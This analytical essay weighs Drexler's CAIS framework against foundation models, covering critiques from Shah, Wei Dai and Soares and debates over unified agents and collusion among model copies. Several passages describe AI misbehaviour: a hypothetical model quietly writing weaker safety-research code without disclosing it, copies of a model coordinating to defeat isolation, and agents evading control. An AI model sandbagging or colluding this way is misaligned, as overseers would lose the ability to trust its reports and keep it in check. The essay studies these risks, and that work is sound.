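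If a service can run on a small network, a huge general model or a team of copies, critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against CAIS. Section 13.3 of Drexler's report strengthens this objection because it makes comprehensive services general by definition. In his 2023 comments, Drexler also repeatedly finds that language models are consistent with what he wrote. In the 2026 essay he says that his framework "anticipated this direction" of development, but he cannot take credit for that while also saying that his work "is not an exercise in prediction".

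But the specialisation claim in CAIS implied that a single trained network would not become the best source of broad capability. That prediction failed, and Drexler has largely conceded the point. Giving up a refuted claim is respectable, but CAIS now predicts less than it originally did, and its remaining claims also need to rule out some possible outcomes.

The services claim would be false if most spending on AI went to systems that run indefinitely towards open-ended goals. A week-long programming job is consistent with the claim because it has a client, a budget and an end. A system with a standing order to make its owner as rich as possible would be a counterexample, and a large market for such systems would refute the claim.

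Drexler's account of automated research is also testable. It would be wrong if AI progress came mainly from one system rewriting itself, with little help from separate tools for writing code, generating data and testing models. In 2023 he added a narrower forecast that leading general-purpose language systems would very likely use several models, even for language tasks. A single network that gave the best results at the lowest cost on all such tasks would prove that forecast wrong.

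The agency claim is the hardest to make precise. It would fail if one system that planned, chose, acted and reviewed its own work clearly outperformed the same models in separate roles. Researchers could test this with Kim and colleagues' method, but on projects lasting months, with equal budgets and human decisions included. They would still have to decide how large an advantage refutes the claim that unified agents offer "little" extra value. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions he leaves underexplored.

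## Do general models make unified agents more likely?

In 2019, Shah was sympathetic to CAIS. He thought it more likely than any one of the alternatives a commenter had listed, because it extended trends already under way. But he doubted that a collection of services would stay ahead for long. He thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better than a structured design wherever it is possible. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on its final results, and the system learns the steps in between. This approach had already overtaken structured design in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be next.

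He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing power. As compute, data and model capacity grew, he expected integrated systems to replace the services task by task. Once somebody could build a unified agent, he expected it to beat the services at most tasks.

Foundation models bear out much of what Shah said about integration, but an integrated system need not be an agent. Shah made this distinction himself after exchanging emails with Drexler. They disagreed about whether AI systems would stay modular and transparent or become opaque and integrated, but they may have disagreed much less about whether opaque systems would pursue long-term goals. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that such systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans. His remaining worry was about "inner optimizers", trained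 networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended.

One commenter, jvmncs, suggested that services could share a model and still be services. For example, a language model might support text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator, each sending back its errors to improve the shared model. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that the shared model would become harder and harder to interpret.

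Another commenter, John_Maxwell, discussed what Shah had called the "one true learning algorithm". He argued that generality and goal-directedness are probably independent, so developers could put such an algorithm into every service without making any of them more like an agent. Shah mostly agreed, but he predicted that if researchers found the algorithm before services were widespread, somebody would use it to build an agent, because there would be large economic benefits that services had not yet captured.

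Maxwell and Shah were discussing a training method, whereas a foundation model is a trained network. Maxwell's point still applies, because one network can serve many clients without pursuing any goal beyond each job. Shah's prediction applies less well, because companies have sold services built on general models for years, and an agent would now have to offer something those services do not.

### A planner with an internet connection

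Wei Dai, also commenting on Shah's summary, doubted that a planning service would be safe just because each job was short and bounded. A planner asked to cure cancer might still produce a plan that kills everyone. A developer in a hurry could also remove whatever makes its plans readable to people and feed them directly to a machine. Shah accepted the first point, but said the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than the planner, which he felt was easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why.

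Later in the discussion, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, and its aim would depend on what the user asked the planner to do. People could also read the plan before the second service carried it out.

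Language models have made Wei Dai's construction much simpler. A developer can run one model in a loop where it proposes a step, calls a tool, reads the result and proposes the next step. The planner and the executor are then the same network, and the software that connects them can be short.

Drexler had expected general agents to be harder to build. In the twelfth section of his report, he admits that services would make agents easier to build, but says that AGI, unlike CAIS, "calls for conceptual breakthroughs". In his 2023 comments on that section, he wrote that language models suggest general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought". He still thought that services had reduced the value of such agents but, as in 2019, that people would probably develop them anyway.

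### What training rewards

Agents that are easy to build do not necessarily pursue goals of their own. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay first published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, Drexler argues that people expect intelligent machines to protect themselves because every intelligence they have known evolved. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and the network's survival is not part of the objective. Drexler compares training to breeding dogs and cattle, which people selected for being useful and pleasant to have around.

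Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Longer jobs require memory and accumulated skill, but he thinks a system can have both without a self to preserve. In a fleet of machines, for example, every machine can benefit from what the others learn, even if no single machine lasts.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can act on goals, including survival. They may do so because developers trained them by reinforcement learning or designed them to keep their goals. Language models also learn from text by people who plan ahead and want to live and gain power, and they may reproduce that behaviour when the context suggests it. Drexler calls all this "contingent agency" and expects it to be easier to correct than a basic drive. He also accepts that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to stay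 in existence and acquire resources, but he thinks this applies only to systems that act on final goals.

The main difficulty is that training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates this with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted. On the same site, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* adds that a drive can help with a task without matching its purpose. Evolution gave people a desire for hot meals, which helped them reproduce for a long time, but people later invented birth control.

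Drexler gives good reasons to think that training does not directly reward survival, but a model could still acquire other goals. His argument is strongest for models trained only to predict text. It is weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning on long projects, because persisting and getting past obstacles help them finish the project and earn reward. Drexler already lists reinforcement learning as a source of contingent agency, but he treats it as an exception, which it will not be if developers use it for most advanced models.

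Suppose a model trained in this way comes to avoid certain kinds of work. When a laboratory asks it to write code for safety research, it writes a weaker program than it could have and doesn't say so. The laboratory sees a finished program and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

Such a case would partly support Drexler, because the disposition would come from a particular course of training and would be very different from an animal's drive to survive. But it would also support his critics, because a disposition the client had not asked for would affect an ordinary assigned task.

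### One entity or millions of copies

Barnett's 2023 essay credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter disagreed, arguing that all copies of ChatGPT were identical, so they had the same memories and roughly the same values, and that an upgrade reached every copy. The commenter therefore saw little reason to expect factions or power struggles among them. The commenter also argued that the number of copies proved nothing, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of a single dangerous agent, had always assumed that it would copy itself.

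Barnett accepted that identical copies count against Drexler's model, but pointed out that GPT-4 did not plot with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals. He said each copy was a bounded service whose values could vary with its prompt, the text a user or developer gives it. The commenter replied that this had more to do with business strategy than with the nature of the models. The commenter said companies were already moving towards agents, and expected a model's values to depend increasingly on its parameters and less on its prompt.

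The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar view in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, basically ten minds are making almost every decision.

Kokotajlo's count is reasonable if the concern is how many different sets of values are in charge. If a model's parameters make it do worse safety research, every laboratory that uses it for that research has the same problem. This is the most extreme case of the shared weaknesses that come from common ancestry.

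But copies with the same values do not automatically act together. They share what they learned in training, but not what each learns while working. Suppose one copy advises the buyer of a house and another advises the seller. The buyer's copy does not know the lowest price the seller would accept, and each copy has instructions to get its client the better deal. To act as one entity, the copies would also need a common aim that outweighed these instructions, and some way to communicate or to predict one another's choices.

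Another commenter on Barnett's essay reported that GPT-4 could detect rule-breaking in its own output when a separate session examined that output without the prompt that had caused it. Copies of a model can therefore catch each other's faults when a prompt causes them, but they are much less likely to catch a fault in their shared parameters.

Barnett could fairly call coordination among copies speculative in 2023. But in August 2026, METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated with one another. This gives the commenter's side evidence beyond the similarity among copies.

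Drexler allows that AI systems might want to cooperate against people, but he thinks developers can make such collusion fail by giving the systems different knowledge, abilities and roles. Some would compete to offer proposals, and others would compete to find flaws in them, keeping no memory of earlier rounds. He adds that defectors already make large human conspiracies difficult, and that deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee" that AI systems fail to align with one another.

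Foundation models make it easy to assign new roles and erase memories, but real diversity is harder to get from systems that share a base model. One reader who found Drexler's argument convincing still thought it depended on careful design and large groups of systems. He expected collusion between only two players with no constraints to become almost certain as their abilities grew. The systems must also actually be isolated, and developers have to test that they are.

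### Soares's dilemma

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, argues that dividing AI into services cannot avoid the central difficulty. Either the separate services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend. Soares presents Drexler's side through an "Imaginary Eric" and warns that he may have misrepresented the real one.

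The real Drexler replied that he had never assumed intelligence must be limited. He argued that collusion, even among superintelligent systems, is fragile under conditions that are "quite natural to implement". He therefore accepts that a service may be extremely intelligent, and relies on other systems to keep it in check.

Foundation models have largely removed the first half of the dilemma, since services built on them are clearly capable enough to matter. But they make the second half more pressing. In 2019 a reader could imagine that only one or two dangerous services would have general intelligence and the rest would be simple tools. Now the planner, the critic and the program that orders the steel may all run on the same general model, with the same dispositions in each.

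A model that quietly did poor work on safety research would be a mild example of what Soares fears. Its disposition would affect the work even though each task was bounded. This would not be the whole alignment problem, since doing a coding task badly is far from planning to seize power. However, Drexler's reply depends on checks that catch this kind of poor work.

Soares's second objection is about timing. He expects AI systems that aren't divided into services to improve very rapidly and "end the world" before people with safer services can stop them. Drexler answers that bounded services can be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and simulating attacks on a defender's own plans. He says people could use them to build strong defences in advance, with far more physical resources than any later attacker would have.

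This plan works only if the services arrive well before the dangerous agents. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai had already asked why there would be time to prepare without opposition from such agents. His best guess was that Drexler was relying on his own claim that agents need conceptual breakthroughs. Shah's own reason was that existing techniques produced systems that optimised only over limited periods, and it was unclear how to go beyond that.

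Both reasons are weaker now. Drexler concedes that agents may be easier to develop than he thought, and general models can work on much longer tasks. Any head start would have to come mainly from responsible organisations staying well ahead of everyone else. Another commenter, PeterMcCluskey, considered that plausible in 2019 but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. This is probably the most serious way foundation models weaken the case for CAIS as a route to safety, and it would apply even if nobody needed agents.

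### Why anyone would want one

Developers are building agents from general models, which now run long tasks by themselves and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Drexler expected people to build agents, so their existence doesn't refute him. Most of these agents are services by his definition, because each job is done for a client and then ends. Under Shah's summary, even agents trained by reinforcement learning are services if their work comes in separate episodes. But longer tasks bring these systems closer to a unified agent, especially if an owner keeps renewing the same assignment and lets the system decide what to do next.

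Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that the burden of proof is heavier for those who say that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous. They have to be right about every design, whereas he needs only one that stays bounded and steerable. This is a good reply to the claim that agents are inevitable, but it is little help in predicting what people will choose to build, because a safe design may still lose customers to a faster or cheaper one.

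In *how and why to read drexler on ai*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) interprets Drexler as saying that agents are possible but "need not be on the critical path to transformative impacts". Cotton-Barratt notes that Drexler says little about when people would still want agents. Some of Drexler's readers have suggested answers.

A reader of Drexler's 2023 comments argued that although services may do everything the productive economy needs, an individual might still want an agent that earns money in any way it can, with almost no supervision. A commenter on Barnett's essay had already sketched a possible reply. If a million people give the same model that order, they will all try the same strategies and compete the profits away, leaving each owner with about the return of an index fund. This is persuasive for share trading, but much less so for fraud, where the profit comes from victims who cannot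 defend themselves. The commenter also worried about fraud, and was not sure that banks would detect it as easily as criminals could commit it.

Unified agents might also be more likely because they can improve themselves. A commenter credited the writer Gwern Branwen with the argument that AI tools tend to turn into agents. Shah understood this to mean that an agent wins because it can improve its own thinking. He gave Drexler's answer that services can improve AI too, but he still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services where possible.

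The most serious suggestion, from another reader of the 2023 comments, is that in a conflict a single agent can observe, decide and act faster than an organisation with separate roles for each. Each country would then feel pressure to match a rival that automated slightly more of its forces, until people had no part in the decisions. Drexler wrote in 2019 that military competition does not by itself create a need for such agents, since what matters is the service they provide. But if the service is a fast response, an architecture that waits for people to read criticisms and choose a plan is worse at providing it.

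Fast reactions do not always require a unified agent, though. Shah's summary suggests that AI services could handle tactical tasks that need quick responses, while people make the important strategic decisions. For example, a missile-defence system can fire within seconds under fixed rules without having any goals beyond stopping the current attack. A unified agent would have a clear advantage only if the strategy had to change faster than people could review it. That could happen in a war between highly automated forces, but it would be unusual when building a factory or developing a drug.
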